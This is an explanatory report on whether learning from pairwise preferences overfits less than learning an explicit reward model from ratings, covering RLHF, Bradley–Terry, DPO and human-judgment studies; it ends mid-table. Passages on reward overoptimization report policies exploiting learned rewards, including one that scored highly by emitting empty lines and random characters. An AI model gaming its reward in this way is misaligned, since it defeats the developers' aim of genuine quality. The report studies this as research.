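# Why learning from preferences may overfit less than learning an explicit reward model

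## What is being compared, and what overfitting means here

Language models first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train them to give answers people prefer, using a record of those preferences that can consist of scores or of choices between answers. They can train the language model on this record directly, or they can first train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a number, and then train the language model to produce answers with high numbers. Either way, the data are scarce and the judges can make mistakes, so the model being trained may overfit, which means it matches its training data so closely that it does worse on other data. According to a textbook and at least one research paper, this risk is lower with choices between answers than with scores.

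In this report, a *rating* is a number that a judge gives to a single answer, and a *comparison label* is a record of which of two answers to the same prompt a judge preferred. For example, a judge rating two explanations of why the sky is blue might give A a 7 and B a 6 out of ten. A stricter judge might give them 5 and 4, but both judges would pick A if they saw the answers together. The comparison label omits how good each answer is and how far apart they are, which the ratings include. It is the same whether A is slightly better or far better, and whether both answers are excellent or both are poor.

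In 2026 most developers work with comparison labels. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook, describes the common practice as training on rankings and keeping ratings as metadata. Judges often mark their preference on a scale, which may have five points, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", or eight points with no tie. Developers usually reduce these marks to a chosen and a rejected answer before training. Chat products also collect a thumbs up or down on single answers. AI models now do some of the judging, though nobody outside the companies knows how much. In mathematics, a program can build the pairs by matching a correct solution with an incorrect one. Where a program can check the answer outright, developers often skip preferences and reward correctness. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course that preferences are for cases with no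 right answer.

### The standard pipeline

The *policy* is the language model being trained. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The *reference policy* is a frozen copy of that model from before preference training, usually one already trained to imitate human-written answers.

The standard way to train a policy on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short segments of an agent's behavior, and the agent had to learn what they wanted from those choices. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to language models, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) laid it out in three steps. First, people compare pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post. Next, the researchers train a reward model to predict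 which summary people will prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the policy to increase the reward model's output. The algorithm they use, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far the policy can move in one update.

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer predicts the next word, while the new one outputs a single score for the whole prompt and answer. This reward model is *explicit* because it is a separate network whose output is the score.

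In the third step the policy does not simply maximize the reward. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the learned reward and $\beta$ a weight that the developers choose. The second term is a penalty on the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$. If the reference policy gives A and B a probability of one half each and the policy still does so, the KL divergence is 0. If the policy has moved to 90% and 10%, it is about 0.37. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty: the learned reward has errors in it, and a policy that maximizes the learned reward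 alone may end up exploiting them.

### From choices to scores

A reward model outputs one number per answer, while a comparison label gives only the winner of a pair. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

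Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. If the judge picked A, the numbers are as follows.

| Reward gap, A minus B | Chance of preferring A | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 7 and 6 give a 73% chance of preferring A, and so do 107 and 106, or 1 and 0. Adding any constant to both rewards changes neither the probability nor the loss. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), comparisons identify only the differences between rewards, so the zero point is a convention. For InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, OpenAI shifted the rewards so that answers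 written by its own labelers averaged 0 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

The shift does no harm in the third step of the pipeline either, since it adds the same amount to the expected reward of every policy. The scale does matter, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. A reward model that exaggerates the gaps between rewards therefore weakens the penalty meant to guard against its errors.

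### What the claim says

Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, make the claim in a passage on how to train reward models. They argue that judges often give inconsistent scores to similar answers, and that a model that fits absolute scores will suffer from this inconsistency. They add that preference data are often very limited, so fitting particular scored answers "might discourage generalization", whereas relative preferences "can promote the learning of more generalized patterns of success and failure". They make an exception for tasks with abundant data and cheap, consistent annotation. The passage is worded cautiously and cites no experiment. *RewardAnything* (2025), which proposes a reward model that follows written principles, states more bluntly that scoring answers one at a time overlooks the differences between them and often leads to "weaker generalization".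 However, that remark comes in a comparison meant to show the advantages of the paper's own method, and the paper also criticizes pairwise comparison.

Neither passage shows that learning from preferences overfits less than learning an explicit reward model. Xiao and Zhu compare two ways of training an explicit reward model, one on ratings and one on comparisons. The standard pipeline already trains its reward model on comparisons, so learning from preferences and learning a reward model are not mutually exclusive. In the same book, Xiao and Zhu praise direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparison labels without a separate reward model, for its simplicity and efficiency. But they say online methods such as PPO may generalize better, because the policy tries out new answers during training.

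### Three separate choices

Anyone who designs such a training run has to decide at least three things, and the claim changes its meaning with each of them.

One difference is whether people label the data with ratings or comparisons. Whether comparisons cancel some of the judges' errors is a question about human judgment, and one can investigate it without training a model.

Another is the loss. A *pointwise loss* fits each answer's score separately, for instance by squaring the difference between the model's score and the judge's rating. A *pairwise loss*, such as the Bradley–Terry loss above, depends only on the difference between two scores. The two losses can rank the same models differently. Suppose the judge rates A 7 and B 6. One model scores them 6.4 and 6.6, so its squared errors add up to 0.72, but it ranks B above A. Another scores them 3 and 2, so its squared errors add up to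 32, but it ranks A above B with the correct gap of 1. The pairwise loss is 0.80 for the first model and 0.31 for the second.

Another choice is whether to train a separate reward model at all. A policy trained with DPO has an *implicit reward*, based on how much more or less probable an answer has become relative to the reference policy, so it can be compared with an explicit reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes experiments in which explicit and implicit reward models learned from the same Bradley–Terry loss, each to a training accuracy above 99.3%. With the loss and the training fit held equal, a difference on new data has to come from the form of the reward model.

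The choices combine fairly freely:

| Label | Loss | Separate reward model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Pointwise | Yes | Regression on five-point ratings |
| Rating, turned into pairs | Pairwise | Yes or no | The UltraFeedback dataset |
| Comparison | Pairwise | Yes | InstructGPT |
| Comparison | Pairwise | No | DPO |

UltraFeedback, in the second row, shows that the line between types of label can blur. According to Lambert, its makers turned ratings into training pairs by matching the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Conversion also works in the other direction. Xiao and Zhu note that if an AI judge outputs "A" with a probability of 80%, that probability can serve as a pointwise target.

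The training loss also doesn't determine how developers use the reward model afterwards. *Llama 2* (2023) trained its reward model with a pairwise ranking loss, then checked the model's scores for single answers against human ratings on a seven-point scale. It found the scores well calibrated and concluded that the model could be used to grade answers one at a time. *Think Before You Score* (2026) recommends the same mixture for image generation, with pairwise supervision for the reward model and pointwise scores for training the generator, partly because pointwise scoring requires fewer evaluations. Scoring sixteen candidate images takes 16 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 120.

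### Three things people call overfitting

*Fitting label noise* means learning the errors in the training labels, which lowers accuracy on new labels. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that labels are noisy. If A's true reward is 1 higher than B's, about 27% of judgments will still favor B, and a reward model that memorizes one of those judgments has fit noise. No model can average a loss below 0.58 on new judgments of such a pair, so a training loss far below 0.58 is a sign of memorization.

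A reward model can overfit even when it is trained on comparison labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when the team shuffled all their comparisons into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit. The labelers had ranked several answers to each prompt, and each ranking yields many overlapping pairs. Four answers, for example, make six pairs, with each answer in three of them, so one pass over the pairs trains the model on each answer three times. To prevent this, the team processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

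*Reward overoptimization* happens later, while the policy is in training. It means raising a learned reward until true quality stops improving or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a substitute for human judges. A large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the truth and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and watched the gold score. At first it rose along with the learned reward, and then it fell while the learned reward kept climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

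$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and declines from there. Varying the KL penalty did not lift this curve in their experiments. A stronger penalty only stopped the policy earlier along it, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings.

The gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as the winner, so the labels contained no random errors. The policies still overoptimized, so clean labels are evidently not enough to prevent it. Training a reward model for four passes over the data instead of one made no difference to the gold score, whereas the InstructGPT team saw overfitting within a single pass. The lack of label noise may explain the difference, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

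*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports both overfitting and overoptimization. The reward model, trained on comparisons, overfitted so readily that the researchers limited it to one pass over the data at a low learning rate. The policy trained against it soon produced empty lines, random characters and unfinished word endings, which the reward model scored highly. Training became much more stable when the researchers rescaled the rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

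An *unbounded score gap* is a difference between two scores that training keeps widening because no finite value minimizes the loss. In the table above, the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.13 to 0.007 as the gap grows, but it never reaches zero. This happens when a pair occurs only once in the data. If the data contain both outcomes for a pair, a finite gap minimizes the loss. With 731 wins for A and 269 for B, that gap is almost exactly 1.

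*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) works through an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first option with the second a thousand times and with the third once. The first option wins that single comparison with probability 73%, and the loss then pushes its learned lead over the third toward infinity. With probability 27% the third option wins, and the loss pushes the gap toward infinity in the other direction. A policy that maximizes the learned reward will then pick an option worth nothing, so one noisy label has produced all three failures. I think the case where the first option wins is more instructive for anyone reading training curves, because the ranking is correct and accuracy is perfect, but the model assigns probability 1 to a preference that 27 judges in 100 would dispute, and its expected loss on new labels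 is infinite.

Zhu and his co-authors describe the familiar sign of an overfitted reward model, a test loss that gets worse after one pass over the data. This can happen equally well because the model has memorized noise or because its reward gaps between correctly ranked answers are overconfident. Only measuring accuracy on new labels can distinguish the two. Training pushes the gaps in real reward models toward infinity, but they never become infinite because the answers share parameters and training stops after a finite number of steps.

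A change that helps with one of these problems can therefore make another worse. Squared error on ratings is lowest when the model predicts the ratings themselves, so the gap between two predicted rewards can't grow without limit, but the model also fits the quirks in how each judge uses the scale. Comparison labels remove the noise from each judge's overall rating level, but the Bradley–Terry loss on a single comparison keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows. DPO drops the separate reward model, so the policy has no reward network to exploit with strings of empty lines. Its loss keeps the same pairwise form, though, so a single comparison still pushes the implicit rewards apart without limit.

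## Comparisons cancel some of the errors in human ratings

The simplest argument for comparison labels is that people may make fewer mistakes when they choose between two answers than when they score each one. If so, a model trained on their choices has less noise to fit. Because this benefit comes from the labels themselves, it should help DPO as much as it helps a separate reward model.

### What goes into a rating

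A rating depends on the rater as well as on the answer. Suppose rater $i$ scores answer $y$ at time $t$. A simple model of the result is

$$\text{rating} = b_i + d_i(t) + s_i\,(q_y + e).$$

Here $q_y$ is the quality of the answer, $b_i$ is the rater's leniency, and $d_i(t)$ is the drift in the rater's standards as the work goes on. The factor $s_i$ describes how widely the rater spreads scores across the scale. It is large for someone who gives mostly 1s and 5s, and small for someone who rarely leaves the middle. The last term, $e$, is noise that differs with each rating, such as the effect of a lapse of attention.

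Raters can differ a lot in the scores they give. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists in Chinese painting scored paintings from 1 to 5. Each specialist's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this spread may come from the paintings, because each of three panels judged a different kind. But all the specialists had studied reference paintings for the levels of the scale and could look at them again while they worked, which may have reduced the spread.

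Drift is harder to see in such figures. *You are an expert annotator* (2024), a paper on the intensity of emotions in text, notes that annotators may reinterpret part of a scale after seeing more examples. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) cite psychological research that attributes this to memory, since raters have to keep an absolute scale in mind and the scale shifts over time.

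Now suppose one rater compares A and B in a single sitting. Leniency and drift are the same for both answers, so they drop out of the difference, which leaves

$$s_i\,(q_A - q_B + e_A - e_B).$$

The comparison label records only whether the difference between the two ratings is positive or negative. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the sign, so how widely a rater spreads their scores doesn't affect the label either. Momentary noise remains, and the difference includes noise from both ratings.

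### How much this can gain

Suppose the true gap between A and B is 0.5 points. Leniency varies between raters with a standard deviation of 1, momentary noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and all raters use the scale in the same way.

If one person rates A and another rates B, the difference between their ratings has a variance of $1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5$, or a standard deviation of about 1.58. The true gap is 0.32 standard deviations, so the ratings put the answers in the correct order about 62% of the time. If one person judges both, the variance falls to $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ and the standard deviation to 0.71, and the order is correct about 76% of the time. To match that accuracy with separate raters, a developer would have to average ratings from five people for A and another five for B.

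The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the underlying model of comparison in 1927. In his model, a judge perceives each item's quality with normally distributed error and picks the item that seems better. The Bradley–Terry model differs mainly in using the logistic function.

However, the improvement from 62% to 76% comes from having one person judge both answers, whether or not they compare them directly. If the same rater scored A and B one after the other, subtracting the scores would also remove the rater's leniency. The two methods would differ only if the rater's standards drifted between the two scores. If the standards shifted by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, the scores would order the answers correctly 72% of the time instead of 76%.

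Comparison labels can therefore be much cleaner than two ratings from the same person only if people are better at comparing than at scoring. In the formula, this means $e$ is smaller when the rater looks at both answers together. Only an experiment can show whether this is true.

### Seven experiments on scoring and comparing

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven such experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 subjects, who were randomly assigned to give either numbers or choices. In one experiment, some subjects estimated the distance between two American cities, while others saw two pairs of cities and chose the pair whose cities were farther apart.

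To compare the two versions, the researchers converted the numbers into orderings by noting which of a subject's answers to two consecutive questions was larger. They counted a tie as half an error, the average a subject would get by flipping a coin. Five of the tasks had correct answers. The other two, rating advertising taglines for a product and rating how relevant images were to the search query "Internet", had none, so for these the researchers counted how often subjects disagreed with each other.

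| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines (disagreement) | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
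| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of images (disagreement) | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

In all seven tasks, people made fewer errors and took less time when comparing than when scoring. Some of the time saved may be due to the format, since people make only one choice when comparing but have to give two numbers when scoring.

Leniency can't explain the errors. Each ordering in the scoring version came from two numbers that the same person gave in answer to consecutive questions, and someone who overestimates every distance by half will still put the distances in the right order. Yet the subjects who estimated distances got the order wrong 46% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare items by scoring each one and then checking which score is higher.

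A small piece of evidence points the other way. Carver, Goffin and Factor (2019), in *Relative and Absolute Self-Ratings of Work Performance*, asked people how they rated their own work. Those who rated themselves relative to others said they first evaluated their performance and then compared it with a reference group. But rating one's own work is very different from judging which of two circles is larger, and people may not know how they arrive at such judgments.

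Most of the seven tasks are also unlike judging a language model's answers. The largest gains came on tasks with a factually correct answer. The tagline task is probably the closest match, since subjects judged short texts for originality, clarity and relevance. The gap there was two percentage points, which could be chance with about 50 people in each version. Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of error, because two people can disagree about a tagline without either being wrong.

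### Other evidence that relative judgments are steadier

Psychologists have found a similar advantage when people judge other people. *Is It All Relative?*, a review in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, covers job performance, attitudes and personality traits. It finds that measurements are more valid when raters compare someone with other individuals or groups than when they use a scale that mentions no one else. Validity is a stronger test than agreement, because raters can agree and still measure the wrong thing.

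Researchers who label text have tested a variant of comparison called best–worst scaling. An annotator sees four items, say A, B, C and D, and picks the one with the most of some property and the one with the least. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains that these two choices order five of the six possible pairs. If A is the best and D the worst, only B and C remain unordered. An item's score is the share of times annotators picked it as best, minus the share of times they picked it as worst.

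Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, collected scores for how positive or negative 3,207 English terms are, once with best–worst scaling and once with a rating scale. For the same total number of annotations, best–worst scaling gave significantly more reliable scores. The difference was clearest with about five or fewer annotations per term. We would expect this if much of the error in ratings comes from differences between raters, since averaging over many raters smooths those differences out. The advantage with few annotations matters for preference training, where most answers get only a few judgments.

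The painting study by Zhao and colleagues is a stricter test because the same specialists used both methods on the same paintings. After scoring 50 paintings each, they rested for two days and then compared 612 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, where 0 means the judges' rankings have nothing in common and 1 means they are identical. Since W uses only each specialist's ordering of the paintings, leniency cannot have caused the gap.

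However, that contrast gives comparisons an unfair advantage, because the ranking from comparisons draws on about 24 judgments of each painting, while the ranking from ratings draws on one. A fairer contrast measures how often the specialists agreed on individual pairs. When the researchers converted each specialist's ratings into a win, loss or tie on the same 612 pairs, all five members of a panel agreed on 28.7% of the pairs. When the specialists compared the paintings directly, all five agreed on 42.4%.

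Even this result could have other explanations. With only five possible scores for fifty paintings, at least 18% of all pairs must tie, so the coarse scale could account for some of the disagreement. The specialists also always scored the paintings before comparing them, so familiarity may have made their comparisons more consistent.

### Ratings and comparisons of AI answers often disagree

Ratings and comparisons often differ on which answer is better, so comparing may not be simply a cleaner way to measure the same thing. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested both methods on answers from Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. One group of 13 people rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared 500 pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. The researchers combined three people's judgments for each item and turned the ratings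 into orderings. The two methods gave different results on about 59% of the pairs.

Most of the disagreements were mild, with one method giving a tie and the other picking a winner. Ratings and comparisons favored opposite answers in 14.2% of all pairs, but that is still about a third of the pairs on which both methods picked a winner.

Some of the disagreement must also come from ordinary differences between people. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth person's comparisons against the majority of the other three, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time. Switching methods therefore changed the labels about as much as asking another person did. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because three people's combined judgment should be steadier than one person's, so the method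 itself probably makes some difference.

The judges' written comments suggest that comparing answers changes what people pay attention to. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred one because it was dense and found the other dull, while people who rated the answers separately marked the dense one down for its density. When people gave number ratings to two answers shown together, the resulting orderings differed from those based on separate ratings on 58% of pairs, about as often as the comparisons did. Seeing a second answer may therefore have this effect even if people still respond with a number.

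The choice between ratings and comparisons mattered again when the researchers evaluated the trained models. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to produce a large set of ratings and a large set of comparisons, and trained a reward model on each. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's score by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers separately, the gains were 4.3 points with the comparison-trained model and 5 with the ratings-trained one. Since the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared under separate ratings, the 11.2-point gain may partly reflect that the reward model had learned what people like when they compare answers.

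### Errors that comparisons keep, and one that they add

Comparisons cancel errors that a rater makes equally on both answers, but not errors that depend on the answer. Suppose every judge in the example above unconsciously adds 0.5 points to the longer answer. If the shorter answer is better by 0.5 points, this bias erases its advantage and the comparison becomes a coin flip. If the judges add a full point, the worse answer wins 76% of the time, and asking more judges makes it more likely to win overall. A shared preference for a confident tone would have the same effect.

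A reward model that learns such a bias isn't overfitting in the usual sense, because new labels from the same kind of judge contain the same bias and the model will predict them well. How common the problem is depends on the data. In the human comparisons that Bansal and colleagues collected, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. They note that other researchers have found judges who favor longer answers, and they don't conclude from their own result that people in general lack this bias.

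Close pairs are another source of error. With a true gap of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the rater in the example picks the better answer only 56% of the time. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives a real case from summarization: 22 people split 11 to 11 over one pair of summaries, while another pair got a unanimous vote. A dataset that keeps only one vote per pair would record both results the same way, as one chosen summary and one rejected. In the Alpaca study, the pairs on which ratings and comparisons disagreed were also rated closer in quality than the pairs on which they agreed.

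Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty with machine translations. They asked 14 students to compare 400 pairs of translations and another 16 to rate the same 800 translations from 1 to 5. The students who compared pairs said the hardest cases were translations that were similar or similarly bad. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. When the researchers dropped the pairs that students disagreed about most, keeping at least 70%, agreement on comparisons rose from 0.24 to 0.35.

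Comparing also adds an error that single ratings don't have, because one answer has to come first. If judges unconsciously give the first answer an extra 0.5 points, the rater in the example is right 92% of the time when the better answer comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. With random order, the average is 71%, down from 76%, removing about a third of the 14 points gained by having one person judge both answers.

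AI judges can be far more sensitive to order. Bansal and his co-authors showed GPT-3.5-Turbo every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed. Their prompt told it to choose one of the two answers, but 47% of the pairs still ended up as ties, so its choice on those pairs seems to have depended on which answer came first. In the painting study, each specialist chose the painting labeled A in 53% to 70% of judgments. The specialists may have had a habit of choosing A, or the paintings labeled A may have been better. Showing each pair in both orders removes the bias but requires twice as many judgments.

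### Can normalizing the ratings do the same job?

If the main problem is that raters differ in leniency and in how they use the scale, a developer could correct for this and keep the ratings. The usual method is to subtract the rater's average from each score, then divide by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. A 4 then counts as below average if the rater's average is 4.5, but above average if it is 2.

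This normalization works better when each person has rated more answers. In the example, suppose that answer quality has a standard deviation of 1 and that the developer estimates each rater's leniency from 50 other answers. Ratings from two different people then order A and B correctly about 75% of the time, almost as often as ratings from one person. With only five other answers per rater, they do so 69% of the time. The normalization also assumes that everyone rates a similar mix of answers. If one rater happened to get the best answers, the developer would mistake some of their quality for leniency and subtract it.

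In the translation study, normalization raised agreement among the students who rated from 0.23 to 0.28, a statistically significant improvement. Agreement on comparisons was 0.24, slightly but not significantly lower than on normalized ratings. Individual students were more consistent with themselves when they compared than when they rated (0.51 against 0.40), but that difference wasn't significant either. The researchers had chosen pairs of similar length and very different quality, which should have made comparing easier than usual.

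Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on normalized ratings and another on comparisons. The ratings model tracked the quality of new translations better, with an absolute correlation of 0.22, against 0.13 for the comparison model. They suspect that both models overfitted the small dataset, especially the comparison model. The argument from cleaner labels predicts the opposite, but the comparison labels in this study weren't clearly cleaner than the ratings.

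The study also reports a much wider gap in favor of ratings, 0.51 against 0.39, after removing the raters who were least consistent with themselves. That left only eight raters for the ratings and five for the comparisons. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) gives 0.51 and 0.39 in criticizing "blanket statements" about the advantages of pairwise comparison. Because these figures match the earlier study's, they should not count as a second finding.

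Normalizing a person's scores by subtracting one constant and dividing by another never changes the order in which that person placed the answers. In the Mechanical Turk and painting experiments, the researchers had already reduced the ratings to each person's own ordering, and comparisons still did better, so normalization could not have closed the gap. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also reports that pairs made from separate ratings tend to give a weaker signal than direct comparisons. It suggests that people who rate items one at a time are often comparing them with items they rated earlier.

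Normalization is therefore most useful when each annotator on a fixed team rates hundreds of randomly assigned answers. It can't correct a single thumbs up from a chat user, because one rating isn't enough to tell whether the user is generous or the answer is good.

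## When cleaner labels outweigh the information lost

A comparison label has only two possible values, while a rating can have five, ten or a hundred. Even if comparisons are less noisy than ratings, they provide less information about each answer, and a model trained on little information can overfit as easily as one trained on noisy labels. Cleaner labels therefore help only if the reduction in noise outweighs the lost information.

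### An argument that ratings can never lose

If a judge gives A a 7 and B a 6, we know that A beats B. A developer can convert ratings into comparison labels but can't recover the ratings from the labels. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing a dataset can't add information about the thing it measures. This seems to imply that developers should always collect ratings, since they could convert them into comparisons and be no worse off than if they had collected comparisons directly.

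In their 2014 paper, Shah and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with seven Mechanical Turk experiments. The objection assumes that a person's direct choice between A and B matches the order of that person's ratings. People made fewer errors when they chose directly, so that assumption is false and the theorem doesn't apply.

The 2014 figures are an uncertain guide to how much cleaner comparisons are than ratings. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) lists the same seven tasks with mostly the same completion times, but several error rates differ. People who estimated distances between cities got 20% of the orderings wrong, rather than the 46% reported in 2014, while people who compared distances got 17% wrong. The advantage reverses for advertising taglines, with 44% disagreement among people who compared them and 42% among people who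 rated them. Comparisons still have lower error rates on the other six tasks, by 2 to 11 percentage points.

### What the sign of a difference retains

Suppose A is better than B by $\delta$, and a judge perceives this difference with normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma$. In Thurstone's model, the comparison label records only whether the perceived difference is positive or negative. A more detailed label would also record its size, for example "A is better by 1.3 points".

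*Fisher information* measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity: with many independent observations, the variance of the best estimate is one divided by the total information. Each perceived difference contains information $1/\sigma^2$ about $\delta$. Its sign contains

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\varphi(t)^2}{\Phi(t)\,(1-\Phi(t))}, \qquad t = \delta/\sigma,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability. The second factor is the share of the information that survives when the judge reports only the sign.

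| True gap, in standard deviations | Chance of picking the better answer | Information that survives | Comparisons needed to match one numeric difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 58% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 84% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 13% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% | 69 |

These figures are arithmetic from Thurstone's model, not results that Shah and colleagues report.

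When two answers are nearly equal, recording only which one the judge prefers loses just a third or so of the information in the difference between their scores. Comparing the answers directly makes up for this loss if it reduces the standard deviation of the judge's error by about 20%. When the answers are far apart, the judge picks the better one almost every time, whether the gap is three standard deviations or four, so the labels contain almost no information about its size. This does no harm if a developer only wants to know which answer is better, since a single label is almost always correct. But a policy trained against a reward model also responds to the size of the gaps.

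Cleaner comparisons can make gap sizes harder to learn. If A is better, a judge who never makes a mistake picks it every time, so the labels don't show whether the gap is small or large. When the gap equals one standard deviation of the error in a numeric difference, a comparison contains at most about 61% of the information in that numeric difference, however much comparing reduces the judge's error. Less noise can make up for the information lost by comparing only if the gap is below about 0.8 standard deviations, at least when the data contain just this one pair.

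### Many answers and a fixed number of judgments

Developers have to judge many answers with a limited budget. In their 2014 paper, Shah and colleagues compare two ways of spending $n$ judgments on $d$ items. Either people rate each item $n/d$ times, or they compare every pair equally often. The researchers calculate the *minimax* error, which is the squared error of the best possible estimation method when the true qualities are the hardest ones for it. With ratings whose noise has standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the error per item is

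$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

With comparisons whose noise has standard deviation $\sigma_o$, and with enough data, it lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}.$$

Here $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o))$, and $B$ is the furthest that any item's quality can lie from the average.

Both errors are proportional to $d/n$, so under either method, doubling the number of judgments halves the error and doubling the number of items doubles it. Ratings gain no relative advantage as data accumulate, even though each one contains more detail. Whatever the size of the dataset, the better method depends on how noisy the two kinds of judgment are and how widely the items differ. The researchers therefore recommend trying both methods on a few items whose true values are known and measuring the noise.

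In practice, however, the constants are too loose to show whether comparisons or ratings are better. If $B$ and $\sigma_o$ both equal 1, $\kappa$ is about 0.022. The theorem then guarantees an advantage for comparisons only when the noise in ratings is more than 100 times the noise in comparisons, and for ratings only when the noise in comparisons is more than 237 times the noise in ratings. Any plausible case falls between these thresholds. The 2015 paper proves the same scaling and leaves the exact boundary to future work. In its simulations, the factor in front of $d/n$ was at most about 9, while the upper bound from 2014 allows about 10,000.

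When there are many items of nearly equal quality, comparisons give more information than ratings if their noise, $\sigma_o$, is less than about 1.13 times the noise in a single rating, $\sigma_c$. If people compared items by subtracting two private ratings, $\sigma_o$ would be 1.41 times $\sigma_c$, and ratings would give more information. Comparisons therefore need about 20% less noise than subtraction would produce, the same reduction as for a single pair.

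The equal scaling also depends on which pairs people compare. Shah and colleagues showed in 2015 that comparing every item with one common item works as well as comparing all pairs, apart from a constant factor. A chain, in which people compare only neighbors such as A with B and B with C, is worse because errors add up along it. The total squared error then grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$ instead of $d^2/n$. If the comparisons split the items into groups with no link between them, no amount of data can place the groups on one scale.

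Preference datasets are split by prompt, because judges compare answers to the same prompt. Ratings could show whether a good poem deserves a higher reward than a good proof, but these comparisons don't. Losing that information matters less because the policy chooses only among answers to the prompt it receives.

### Which method won on real data

The researchers also fitted both models to their own data from three tasks with known answers. In each of 100 trials, they randomly drew five people who had rated items and five who had compared them, then estimated the true values from each group's judgments. They rescaled the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1 before measuring the errors. They also used Kendall's tau to measure how well the estimates ordered the items, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is an order unrelated to the truth.

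| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Kendall's tau, comparisons | Kendall's tau, ratings |
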